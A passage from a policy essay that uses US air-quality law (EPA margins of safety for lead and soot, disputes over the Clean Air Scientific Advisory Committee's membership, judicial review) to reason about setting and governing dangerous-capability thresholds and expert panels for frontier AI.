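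The best argument for keeping costs out is that when officials weigh them against harms, costs can count for too much because they are easier to document. Developers can show in detail what a delay would cost them this quarter, while the deaths a threshold might prevent are uncertain and may never occur. Scalia called cost "so full of potential for canceling the conclusions drawn from direct health effects", and this imbalance adds to the danger. A harm-only threshold also gives developers a strong incentive to invent better safeguards if they cannot sell a model until its safeguards withstand a specified attack, just as the emission limits encouraged the development of the catalytic converter. A limit based on what today's safeguards can affordably achieve would weaken that incentive.

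Air quality law can exclude costs from the limit because it allows so much time for compliance. If an AI threshold blocks releases, legislators would need to provide flexibility another way. They could let a developer offer the model only to vetted users at first, or let a public official grant a temporary waiver with published reasons. A company could apply for a waiver because a rival had released a comparable model, and the official would have to consider the total risk since a fixed date.

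This arrangement seems better suited to AI than a single calculation, mainly because estimates of catastrophic risk are so poor that a confident forecast of benefits would usually outweigh them. Its weak point is that officials might grant a waiver every time a competitor moved, and the risk would then rise much as it does in the table. A fixed baseline would at least make the increase visible, and the law could cap the total risk that waivers add.

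## How large should the margin of safety be?

A cap on total risk has to allow for errors in the estimates behind it. The Clean Air Act allows for them by requiring "an adequate margin of safety", but Congress did not say how much is adequate, and EPA has no general formula. The best guide to what the phrase means is the agency's arithmetic, which is clearest for lead because EPA has twice derived a limit for it in a few lines.

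### Lead in 1978

EPA designed its first lead limit to protect children aged one to five. It measured their exposure in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) and worked backwards to the air:

target average in children's blood: 15 µg/dL

− lead from food and other sources besides air: 12 µg/dL

= room left for lead from air: 3 µg/dL

÷ rise in blood lead for each µg/m³ of lead in air: 2

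= limit: 1.5 µg/m³

*Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (Wright, 1980), the D.C. Circuit opinion that upheld the limit, describes two ways the agency reached the target of 15. In its December 1977 proposal, the agency based the target on the lowest level at which researchers had reported a chemical change in children's red blood cells. The change is an early sign that lead is disrupting the production of haem, which carries oxygen. An average of 15 would still have left about half of all children above that level, and industry experts said the change was harmless.

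In the final rule of October 1978, EPA accepted that the change became harmful only at about 30 µg/dL. It made 30 the maximum safe level for an individual child and decided to keep 99.5% of children below it. Blood lead varies between children even when they breathe the same air, so the median had to be well under 30. EPA assumed a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies the level by a fixed factor. The top 0.5% of children begins about 2.58 standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies the level by 1.3, that cut-off is about twice the median, so the median must be about 15 µg/dL.

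EPA put its margin of safety in two places. It chose a maximum level of 30, when anaemia began at 40 and damage to the nervous system at 50, and it aimed to keep 99.5% of children within that level, when it could have chosen 95% or 99.9%. Letting the other 0.5% exceed it was a decision about acceptable risk. The country had about 20 million children under five, so 100,000 of them could have exceeded 30 if air everywhere had only just met the limit. EPA (1978) told the public that the standard was based on "preventing children in the U.S. from exceeding" that level, and did not mention the 0.5%.

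The lead industry mostly wanted a limit of 5 µg/m³. The same arithmetic gives an average blood lead level of 22 µg/dL (5 × 2 + 12), which would put about one child in eight above 30 µg/dL.

The subtraction is the weak point in EPA's derivation, because 3 is a small difference between two larger numbers and a small error in either one changes the limit a lot. If other sources had contributed 13 instead of 12, the limit would have been 1.0, and with 11 it would have been 2.0. Yet Wright reports that no public comment seriously questioned the figure of 12.

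EPA's estimate that sources other than air contributed 12 µg/dL was probably the least accurate figure in the calculation. Young children's average blood lead fell from about 15 µg/dL in the late 1970s to between 1 and 2 by the early 2000s, largely because the country phased out leaded petrol (EPA 2008). The total from all sources was by then far below 12. Much of the lead that EPA had attributed to other sources had probably come from car exhausts too, after settling on soil, dust and crops. EPA's margin covered the disputed points but not this error, which both sides shared.

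### One margin or several?

The Lead Industries Association and the mining company St. Joe Minerals sued. They pointed out that the Act requires a "margin" of safety, in the singular, and said that EPA had added four: the maximum of 30, the 99.5%, the 12 from other sources and the ratio of 2 between blood and air. The association thought that studies of children supported a ratio of 1.3, which would have raised the limit to 2.3 µg/m³. St. Joe wanted EPA to first find the level that protects health and then reduce it by one stated margin.

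EPA replied that only the 30 and the 99.5% were margins. It described the other two figures as scientific judgements about conflicting evidence. Studies of children had reported ratios from 1.2 to 2.3, so a ratio of 2 was towards the cautious end of the reported range.

Wright agreed with EPA. He wrote that adding a margin at the end was one approach but "not the only possible method", and that Congress had left this policy choice to the Administrator. He also rejected the association's demand for proof that an effect was clearly harmful, because Congress wanted the agency to err on the side of caution. St. Joe had argued that EPA should consider what industry could afford when setting the margin, but the court found no support for that in the Act.

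The association had also asked why a buffer against anaemia at 40 required a maximum of 30 when 35 might do. The court did not have to answer, because it found enough evidence of harm at 30 itself. Its ruling therefore lets an agency add a margin at any step but gives almost no guidance on how large the margin should be.

### Lead in 2008

By 2008 researchers had linked lead to lower intelligence in children with blood levels well below 10 µg/dL, and they had found no safe level. The "maximum safe" level of 30 had been at least three times too high, even though EPA had chosen it partly as a buffer. With no safe level to start from, the agency estimated how many IQ points children would lose at a given limit:

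lead in air × rise in blood lead per µg/m³ × IQ points lost per µg/dL

= 0.15 × 7 × 1.75

= 1.8 points

EPA had decided that children's estimated IQ loss from lead in air should stay under 2 points, and a limit of 0.15 µg/m³, a tenth of the old one, met that requirement. EPA estimated the loss by multiplying the air lead level by 7, the ratio of blood lead to air lead, and then by 1.75, the IQ points lost per µg/dL of blood lead. The ratio had risen from 2 to 7, partly because newer estimates counted more of the lead that children swallow after it settles. The 1.75 was the median of four studies of children with fairly low exposure.

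Other defensible inputs give quite different answers. The table shows the estimated loss of IQ points at the limit EPA chose.

| Rise in blood lead per µg/m³ of air lead | Lowest study (1.56 points per µg/dL) | Median (1.75) | Highest study (2.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Five of the nine combinations exceed the ceiling of 2. EPA used the central value for both inputs, so the formula itself contains almost no margin of safety. With those inputs, a limit of 0.16 would also have passed.

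EPA told critics that it had built the margin into every element of the standard. For example, no three-month average may exceed the limit at any time in three years. The 1.8 points are also an average for the children who live with the dirtiest air, so most American children would lose less. These protections are real, but EPA acknowledged that it could not say what share of the country's children they covered, which meant nobody could work out how large the whole margin was.

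The ceiling of 2 points was the most important choice, and EPA's explanation for it was weak. The agency found no accepted guidelines on how much IQ loss is too much, and it wanted a whole number for clarity. A ceiling of 1 point would also have met that preference, and would have given a limit of about 0.08 µg/m³. EPA added that it had not found a loss of 2 points acceptable and was using the figure only with this method. That distinction is hard to accept, because the figure had the same effect on the limit as an acceptable loss would have had.

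### Soot in 2020 and 2024

For soot, EPA starts from the average concentrations that people breathed in studies of illness and death. Researchers are most confident of a link to harm near a study's average, because most of their data lie there. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) set today's limit of 9.0 µg/m³. The Administrator started from the lowest such average in the key US studies, 9.3 µg/m³, and chose a limit "somewhat below" it, which was about 3% lower.

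In 2020, his predecessor had instead averaged the studies' averages, got 13.5, and kept the limit at 12, which was 11% lower. The looser limit therefore had the larger margin as a percentage. People can learn very little from such a percentage unless they also know which figure the agency measured it from.

New evidence explains part of the change, since the study with the 9.3 average came out after the earlier review. The rest came from using the lowest average instead of the mean of all the averages. The 2020 method sensibly kept the limit from depending on one possibly flawed study. But if the study with the lowest average is sound, the 2024 method better fits a duty to protect health, because other studies that find harm at 14 or 15 don't make 9.3 safer.

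Industry groups said that EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. An area has to meet the limit at its most polluted monitor, so most residents breathe cleaner air than that monitor records. EPA had written that a limit 15% to 18% above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below that average. For the study with an average of 9.3, that would be a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. EPA replied that people living near the most polluted monitor should also breathe less soot than the people in the study. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reply when it upheld the limit in June 2026. So the margin is about 3% for people near the most polluted monitor and roughly 17% for a typical resident of the same area.

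### Toxic pollutants and the two-step method

A separate section of the Act required an "ample" margin of safety for especially toxic pollutants such as vinyl chloride and benzene, which can cause cancer. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, the full D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had wrongly based the limit on the available technology. Under Judge Robert Bork's opinion, EPA must first decide, based only on health, what level of risk is acceptable. It may then consider cost and technology when deciding how much stricter to make the limit.

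EPA put numbers on both steps in its 1989 benzene rule. It presumes that a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person's added chance of cancer is no more than about 1 in 10,000, assuming 70 years of breathing the highest concentration near the source. That is roughly 1 in 700,000 per year. In the margin step, EPA tries to bring as many people as cost and feasibility allow down to a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Congress preserved this approach when it rewrote the section in 1990.

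Suppose a factory's nearest neighbour faces a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000. The EPA would normally require the factory to cut this to about 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost. If a filter could then reduce the risk to 2 in 100,000, the agency could require it or decide it was too expensive for the benefit.

Under this method, EPA first sets a level of acceptable risk without considering costs, and can then consider them when it sets the margin, as St. Joe had wanted. The method is also much more open than the lead rule. Anyone can object that 1 in 10,000 is too high, whereas EPA denied that the 2 IQ points in its lead rule were an acceptable loss. But high costs can reduce the margin to nothing and leave some people at the maximum risk. EPA can also relax the 1 in 10,000 limit, which is only a presumption, when it considers an estimate doubtful.

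The order of these steps is worth copying for AI, even though the numbers are not yet available. Legislators could first specify a level of ability that no model may offer without strong safeguards, whatever the commercial loss. They could then require further precautions below that level where these are affordable.

### Margins in AI thresholds

AI developers need a margin because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build, a reason that matters less for air pollution. The Frontier Model Forum notes that addressing biological and cyber risks before release may take significant resources and lead time. Its brief does not suggest how far below a dangerous ability a test should trigger a warning.

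Some early company frameworks did give figures, based on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase. It also aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would arrive.

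Anthropic's buffer was therefore larger than the gap between its tests, as it must be. In the worst case, a model narrowly passes one test, and the next comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. That leaves a further 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) before the model reaches the dangerous level. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, the company has about ten weeks to respond. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold in a year, it has about five. The buffer is the same size in both cases, but five weeks may be too short to build safeguards.

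Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach in tests before it acquires a critical ability. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It sped up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach the critical level within months.

Companies have also activated safeguards because they could not show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models could significantly help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help, so it added filters against such requests and tightened security against theft of the model. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without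 definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

This practice puts the burden of proof on the developer, but "cannot rule out" is as vague as "adequate". A company that wants 99% confidence will activate its safeguards much earlier than one that accepts 80%, and none of these three announcements gave a figure. The companies also gave up fairly little, since the filters blocked a narrow range of requests and all three models went on sale. Like Anthropic's 2026 declaration on AI research, these decisions don't show what a company would do if the precaution meant withholding the model.

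The EU's Code of Practice is the most specific official text on AI margins. It requires a margin that is "appropriate" to the risk and takes account of uncertainty about three things:

- the model, whose abilities may improve after the assessment
- the assessment, which may have missed some of the model's ability or belong to a type that has been inaccurate before
- the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

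These are the right uncertainties to consider, but the Code does not specify how to combine them or how much confidence to require. A company could comply with a large buffer or a tiny one, as long as it gave reasons.

### Choosing the size of a buffer

The margin of safety should cover what can go wrong between one test and the time safeguards are working. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model becomes dangerous when a skilled attacker could get it to score 60 out of 100 on a certain test. New versions gain 2 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs one month to install safeguards. Attackers eventually get 5 points more out of a model than the testers do. Scores from repeated tests of the same model have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance that a dangerous model goes undetected because it happened to score low.

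| What the buffer covers | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement before the next test | 3 months × 2 | 6.0 |
| Improvement while safeguards go in | 1 month × 2 | 2.0 |
| Ability that the testers miss | estimate | 5.0 |
| Random error in the test | 1.64 × 4 | 6.6 |
| Total | | 19.6 |

The developer should therefore act when a model scores about 40. If it tested every month, it could wait until a model scored 44. If the regulator accepted only a 1% chance of a misleading score, the trigger would fall to about 38. If progress became twice as fast, the trigger would fall much further, to about 32. A developer that had calculated its buffer from last year's pace would then act too late even if its tests were excellent, so developers need to recalculate the buffer whenever progress speeds up.

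Only the 5% is a value judgement. The other figures are estimates, and the hardest to check is how much ability testers miss, because that ability may not show until attackers have found it.

Larger buffers also cause more false alarms. A model that scores 40 here could be more than seven months away from being dangerous. Most users will hardly notice if the trigger only switches on a filter, but if it stops development, the developer and anyone who would have benefited from the model lose those months. It makes sense, then, to use an early trigger for safeguards that cause little disruption and a later one for a halt. The later trigger still needs its own buffer so that the halt begins before the model becomes dangerous.

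### Does stacked caution hide the choice?

The lead industry lost its case, but its complaint about multiple margins has some mathematical basis. Suppose a limit depends on three uncertain numbers multiplied together, and for each one an official picks a cautious value that has only a 5% chance of being too low. If the three are independent and equally uncertain, the chance that the true product exceeds the official's figure is about 0.2%. An official who meant to accept a 5% chance of error has unintentionally accepted a much smaller one. The public sees the three technical assumptions but not their combined effect, which may be a far stricter limit than anyone would have defended openly. The same method can also hide a lax limit, since an official can point to one cautious input while the others are lenient.

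EPA's defence is that different uncertainties need different treatment. It told the court in 1980 that how cautious to be depends on how uncertain the evidence is, how many people are affected and how severe the effect is. St. Joe's alternative also requires subtracting the margin from a known safe level, and lead turned out not to have one.

The history of lead supports EPA's view of how much caution was needed. Petitioners counted four margins of safety in a limit that EPA later judged ten times too high. Wright noted that Congress had already found such margins often turned out "very modest or nonexistent" as new research appeared. This record is somewhat one-sided, because researchers usually look for harm below the current limit and seldom check whether a limit is needlessly strict, but that bias can hardly explain a tenfold error.

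But a large margin can still be made public. The buffer calculation above uses best estimates in every row except the last, which shows the regulator's caution as a single percentage. An AI regulator could require this format from every developer, and publish the trigger it chose next to the one that best estimates alone would give. For lead in 2008, the best-estimate figure would have been 0.16 µg/m³ and the chosen one 0.15, not counting the protection from the strict averaging rules. Parents and smelter operators could then have argued about whether that difference was adequate.

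## Can expert panels keep politics out?

A published margin of safety shows how cautious an official was, but most people still have to trust the estimates behind it. EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) exists to check those estimates for them, and it has often made evidence hard to ignore. But each time the White House has changed parties since 2017, the new administration has replaced most or all of the committee's members. It can do this because the law lets the EPA administrator, who receives the committee's advice, choose its members.

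### A committee that EPA cannot abolish

CASAC had a predecessor with no basis in statute. The Surgeon General set up an air quality committee in 1968, and it moved to EPA when the agency opened in 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, EPA abolished it during a series of reorganisations that began in 1974, over the strong objections of its chairman and members. At the time, the committee was drafting a report that recommended revising all the scientific documents behind the air quality standards.

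In 1977 Congress wrote a committee into the Clean Air Act. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, in govinfo's official online edition, requires the Administrator to appoint an "independent scientific review committee" of seven. The members must include a physician, someone to represent the states' air pollution agencies and at least one scientist from the National Academy of Sciences. The committee reviews each standard every five years and recommends changes. The Administrator may reject its advice but has to explain why.

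The Act does not specify how long members serve, who nominates them or when the Administrator may dismiss them. Custom filled these gaps for decades. Members came mostly from universities and private research institutes and generally served two consecutive three-year terms. The larger specialist panels were also a custom, with 22 members for particles and 23 for ozone in the mid-2000s reviews.

A second statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. It also requires safeguards against "inappropriate influence" by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. Nobody has yet used these requirements to save a CASAC member's seat.

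An Administrator can also weaken the committee without changing its members. In September 2006 CASAC unanimously told the Administrator that his new soot standard did not provide an adequate margin of safety. That December EPA ended the committee's role in approving the staff's paper on policy options and let political appointees help choose which studies to review. The agency said it wanted to finish reviews on time, which it had consistently failed to do. The committee has since regained its role in reviewing the drafts.

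### The grant ban and the missing specialists

In October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred holders of EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says he aimed to remove what he and others saw as a bias in favour of regulation.

The worry has some basis, because a scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA money may hesitate to tell the agency that it is wrong. But employees of companies that EPA regulates have at least as much reason to hesitate, and the ban did not apply to them. According to Courthouse News, an appeals judge in Boston also noticed that the ban covered grant holders at state universities but not scientists elsewhere in state government.

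EPA barred grant holders from serving on its advisory committees, forcing affected members to choose between their grants and their seats. The number of academics on the committees fell sharply, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA’s Science Mandates*. Scientists and advocacy groups filed three lawsuits. Two trial courts ruled they had no power to review the ban, but appeals courts reversed both decisions in 2020. A judge in New York cancelled the ban in April of that year. The D.C. Circuit criticized the directive for containing "not a peep" about EPA's earlier policy of allowing grant holders to serve, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

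EPA lost because it had not explained the change, so it could have tried again with better reasons. The victory also came late, after the ban had lasted two and a half years. EPA finished its review of the soot standard eight months after the ban ended.

By then the committee had also lost its specialists. On 10 October 2018, EPA, under Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the panel of experts on particles (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). The agency had also replaced members of CASAC itself, and the seven now had to review the soot evidence alone. In April 2019 their chair, the risk consultant Tony Cox, wrote to Wheeler about the problem. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments* (2026), which cites that letter, says the seven had found they lacked the expertise to judge whether the standards were adequate. This is better evidence than a complaint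 from the dismissed scientists would be, because Cox served under the administration that had dismissed them.

Exactly a year later, the dismissed scientists met as a panel of 20 experts, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In a letter to Wheeler, they advised that the soot standards must be strengthened, based on health studies published since the previous review in 2012, according to Common Dreams (2019). They recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10.

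The official committee could not agree. According to the D.C. Circuit's later summary, some members wanted to keep the limit at 12 because they thought the evidence linking soot to death and serious illness was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that had found harm in places where the air was already cleaner than the limit required. Wheeler kept the limit at 12 in December 2020. Because the experts disagreed, he could have cited scientific advice for either decision.

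### Two mass dismissals

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA Administrator, dismissed the entire committee and invited its members to reapply. EPA (2021) gave three reasons: the grant ban, the loss of the specialist panels, and appointments that had not followed the agency's normal procedure, as congressional auditors had noted in 2019. Only the ban and the appointments had affected who sat on the committee, and Regan could have restored the panels without dismissing anyone.

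Regan replaced EPA's broader Science Advisory Board at the same time. More than 45 advisers lost their seats on the two bodies, including some whose terms had not run out, according to PBS's *EPA chief reinstates science advisory board he dismantled*. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that Republicans called the dismissals an apparent "political purge". The seven clean air advisers Regan named in June included two Trump appointees who had reapplied. The other five worked at universities or research institutes, and none of the seven came from industry. The new chair, Elizabeth Sheppard, had sued EPA over the grant ban.

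Cox, whom Regan had not reappointed, then also sued, with Stanley Young, a statistician who had served on the Science Advisory Board. They argued that a fairly balanced committee needed someone with industry experience, and that the new members all favoured stricter limits. They also said that five of the seven held EPA grants and would "rubberstamp" what the agency wanted, though EPA disputed some of the grants.

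Cox and Young lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2022). The judge thought it might be wise to include industry but found that the law did not require it. He ruled that a mix of disciplines was enough to balance a scientific committee, and this one had experts in toxicology, respiratory medicine, ecology and biostatistics. EPA had pointed out that companies were well represented on its separate advisory committee for clean air policy, where 17 of 40 members had industry ties. The judge also accepted that Cox and Young "may be right" about the shared views of the scientific committee's members.

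On conflicts of interest, he relied on federal ethics rules that allow advisers to work on general policies as long as the policy has no special effect on them or their employer. A professor with an EPA grant can therefore advise on a national soot limit, and so can a steel company employee, since the limit affects the whole industry. Pruitt's ban had tightened the rule for the professor but not for the steel company employee.

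In July 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit cancelled this modest ruling in *S. Stanley Young, Dr. v. EPA* (2024) and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the claims. The appeals judges reasoned that nobody has a right to a seat and that the two men had not shown that the selection was slanted against them, so the men lacked standing to sue. The judges suggested that the owner of a regulated company might have a stronger claim to be affected by the committee's work. The requirement of fair balance still applies, but a scientist whom EPA passes over will find it very hard to enforce.

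The next purge came within days of President Trump's return to office in January 2025. Acting Administrator James Payne emailed all the members that EPA was resetting the committee, four months after EPA (2024) had announced a round of appointments. An agency spokesperson said the move would "reverse the politicization" of the advisory bodies under Biden. Regan had likewise spoken of reversing "deficiencies" left by his predecessors. Michigan Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* quotes a dismissed member, the air pollution researcher Barbara Turpin, who was "disappointed" but "not surprised".

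### The 2026 committee

The seats stayed empty for more than 13 months. In March 2026 Administrator Lee Zeldin appointed both men who had sued over their exclusion, making Cox chair again and Young a member. The other five members are a retina surgeon, one official each from the Texas and Indiana environmental agencies, and one employee each from the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons. Their terms last two years.

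EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) promised "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice and said that a second state official would give the states a stronger voice. States have a good case for a stronger voice, since they run the monitors and write the clean-up plans. The National Association of Manufacturers welcomed the choices in *EPA Appoints New CASAC*, saying it looked forward to standards that "support manufacturers in delivering prosperity and innovation", an aim that Congress left out of the test for setting limits.

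Critics object mainly to the new committee's lack of expertise. Reilly and Guillén (2026) report in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that Zeldin chose no academic researchers, although many were nominated and they usually make up most of the committee. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group* describes the new committee as unusual for its many members with ties to polluting industries and its limited expertise in health effects research.

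The criticism about expertise is stronger. The committee does have two toxicologists, but the soot limit rests largely on studies of whole populations, and academics conduct most of those. The retina surgeon meets the Act's requirement for a physician as fully as a lung specialist would, so required seats guarantee little beyond a credential.

The new committee held its first public meeting on 22 July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals. Former members and two advocacy groups asked EPA to appoint specialist panels for the reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide, and reminded the agency of Cox's 2019 letter. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reported the next day that the same groups were also bringing dismissed advisers together in a shadow committee.

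A shadow committee can keep expert criticism in public view, but the Administrator has no special duty to answer it. Such a committee also depends on open evidence. The scientists who met in 2019 could read the same published studies as the official committee, but dismissed AI advisers could do much less because they would lose access to unreleased models and internal test results.

### Why the seats are worth fighting over

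Courts give weight to CASAC's advice. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the soot limit of 9 in June 2026, it listed the committee's unanimous advice among the Administrator's good reasons for changing course. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law firm's commentary, had earlier called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review". That is an exaggeration, since Stephen Johnson's 2008 health limit for ozone survived in court although it was weaker than his advisers wanted.

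An Administrator with a friendly committee also avoids having to explain a disagreement. Replacing the members takes an email and some months of delay, a small setback compared with losing a national standard in court. The requirement to explain disagreements makes officials take advice seriously, but it also gives them a motive to control who gives it. Foley Hoag's commentary suggests that repeated overhauls could lead judges to trust the committee less. That loss of trust would weaken the motive, but only by making the advice less useful.

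One member's change of mind suggests that evidence still mattered. In 2022 the new committee all agreed that the soot limit of 12 was too weak. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would be adequate. Two members had also served on the divided committee of 2020. One of them had wanted to keep the limit at 12 then, but now found it inadequate in light of the latest studies.

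Replacing members cannot explain why the same person changed position, though new colleagues might, and a single case is weak evidence. The independent panel of 2019 had also reached 8 to 10 before the newest studies came out, so a different group of experts could reach that range without them. Sheppard sat on both that panel and the 2022 committee, so the two groups were not fully independent of each other. Most likely, new data made 12 hard for anyone to defend, while the choice of members largely determined how far below 12 the committee would go.

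### AI panels

Three AI bodies, one of which never came into existence, differ from CASAC in useful ways.

| Panel | Who chooses the members | Ties to industry | What happens to its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASAC | The EPA Administrator | Allowed, with financial disclosure | The Administrator must explain any important departure |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Members must be independent of AI developers | The Commission may investigate after an alert |
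| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members must disclose conflicts | No government has to respond |
| California's Board of Frontier Models (vetoed) | The governor (five) and leaders of the legislature (four) | One seat for the AI industry | Changes to the compute threshold would have needed its approval |

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office. The European Commission, which contains the Office, selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and they advise on which models should carry extra duties. They must publish their interests, and the rules on their independence from developers are stricter than any that apply to members of the US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee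 (CASAC).

The experts' independence from the Commission is much weaker. The Commission can let an unwelcome expert's term lapse after two years, and the Act itself does not protect experts from dismissal or oblige the Commission to act on their alerts. The panel is large enough that replacing a few members would hardly change its majority, but all the terms could end together. If the panel's alerts begin to cost developers money, the Commission will come under the same pressure as an EPA Administrator.

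The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Because the General Assembly appoints them, no single government can dismiss the whole panel. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointments in February 2026. However, the panel has very little power. Its annual summary of the evidence must be "non-prescriptive", so it cannot recommend a threshold, and governments have less reason to try to control it.

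California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given experts the most power. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would have revised the law's compute threshold every year from 2027, and each revision would have needed the board's approval. The governor would have chosen five members, subject to state Senate confirmation, and leaders of the two legislative chambers would have chosen the other four.

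Splitting the appointments would have made a purge harder, because a governor could have filled only five of the nine seats and would have needed the Senate's consent for each new member. But five is a majority, so a governor whose party controlled the Senate could still have remade the board. Developers would also have gained more from a veto over the threshold than from any influence over CASAC's advice.

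### Rules that would have prevented the purges

The mass dismissals of 2021 and 2025 would have been unlawful if the Administrator could remove members only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Fixed terms alone would not have been enough, because both dismissals removed people mid-term. But for-cause protection also preserves whatever slant a committee already has. If it had applied in 2021, Cox would have kept his seat until his term expired, and there might have been no unanimous advice in 2022.

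Staggered terms, which expire in different years, prevent a new administration from filling every seat at once. They work only if the terms are long. The share of seats that expire during one four-year presidency is:

share of seats = 4 ÷ length of term in years

With seven-year terms, a president's appointees would fill four of CASAC's seven seats, a majority, within four years. With three-year terms, they would fill all seven before the presidency ended. Terms would have to be longer than eight years to keep a one-term president's appointees below half the seats. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms, so a president can normally expect to fill two of the board's seven seats in one term.

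Nine-year terms would suit air pollution much better than AI. An expert who began one in 2017 would have served until this year, and the models that now worry regulators barely resemble those of 2017. An AI panel could give long terms to a small core of members and bring in specialists for a single review, much as CASAC used to do with its pollutant panels. The statute would have to require those specialists, or an official could dispense with them, as Wheeler did.

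Staggered terms and protection from removal don't control who fills a vacancy. The law could do that by making officials choose from a list someone else has drawn up. The EPA Administrator already picks the seven members of a scientific panel on pesticides this way, from twelve nominees, six from the National Institutes of Health and six from the National Science Foundation. The president appoints the heads of both agencies, so a list from the National Academies, which are private, would be harder for a president to influence.

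Such a list would probably contain mostly established academics, close to what Cox and Young complained about in 2021. The problem is worse in AI, where many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the developers or own shares in them. A law could reserve a minority of seats for people with industry experience and bar them from voting on their own employer's models. The law should also define conflicts of interest, so that no official can exclude one group by directive, as Pruitt did with grant holders.

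A simpler rule would have members stay until their successors take office. If Congress had combined this rule with removal protection, EPA would have had advisers throughout 2025. The rule also needs a deadline for new appointments, because otherwise an official who likes the existing members could keep them indefinitely by never replacing them.

Protection from dismissal is also the feature most open to legal challenge in the United States. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the Supreme Court has been limiting Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down such protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. The Court distinguished that agency from expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power. In 2025, it let President Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while their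 lawsuits continued, although statutes protected them from dismissal.

Congress can protect experts from removal much more securely if their panel only gives advice than if it sets limits or can veto them. For a federal AI panel, this favours giving advisers protected seats and requiring the official who makes the decision to answer them in writing. The *Seila Law* line of cases concerns the federal government, so a state such as California could protect a more powerful board if its own constitution allowed it.

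## What can courts do about a disputed threshold?

A duty to answer advisers in writing matters little unless somebody can enforce it, and courts do this for air quality standards. People and companies harmed by a new limit have 60 days to challenge it, and Congress requires them to file in the D.C. Circuit. The judges can send the limit back to EPA for better reasons (a remand) or cancel it (vacatur), but they cannot choose a different number.

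### What the judges review

Judges ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, and whether the agency used that power reasonably. A limit fails the second test if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The D.C. Circuit explained in June 2026 that an agency can fail this test by relying on something Congress told it to ignore, overlooking an important part of the problem, giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or making a decision too implausible to pass as a difference of expert opinion.

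On scientific questions, the judges give EPA "an extreme degree of deference" because it has the expertise and Congress gave it the job. But they consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so government lawyers can't defend a limit with better reasons they think of later. The judges can therefore uphold a limit they would not have chosen, or reject a defensible one because EPA's original reasons were inadequate.

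### Four earlier rulings

Power plants and refineries sometimes release bursts of sulphur dioxide, which can set off asthma attacks. EPA found that five minutes at 0.60 ppm affected at least a quarter of people with asthma who were breathing hard, often badly enough to make them stop what they were doing or use an inhaler. Its studies implied that up to 41,500 people a year might react this way. EPA still declined to set a five-minute limit in 1996, calling the bursts "localized, infrequent and site-specific".

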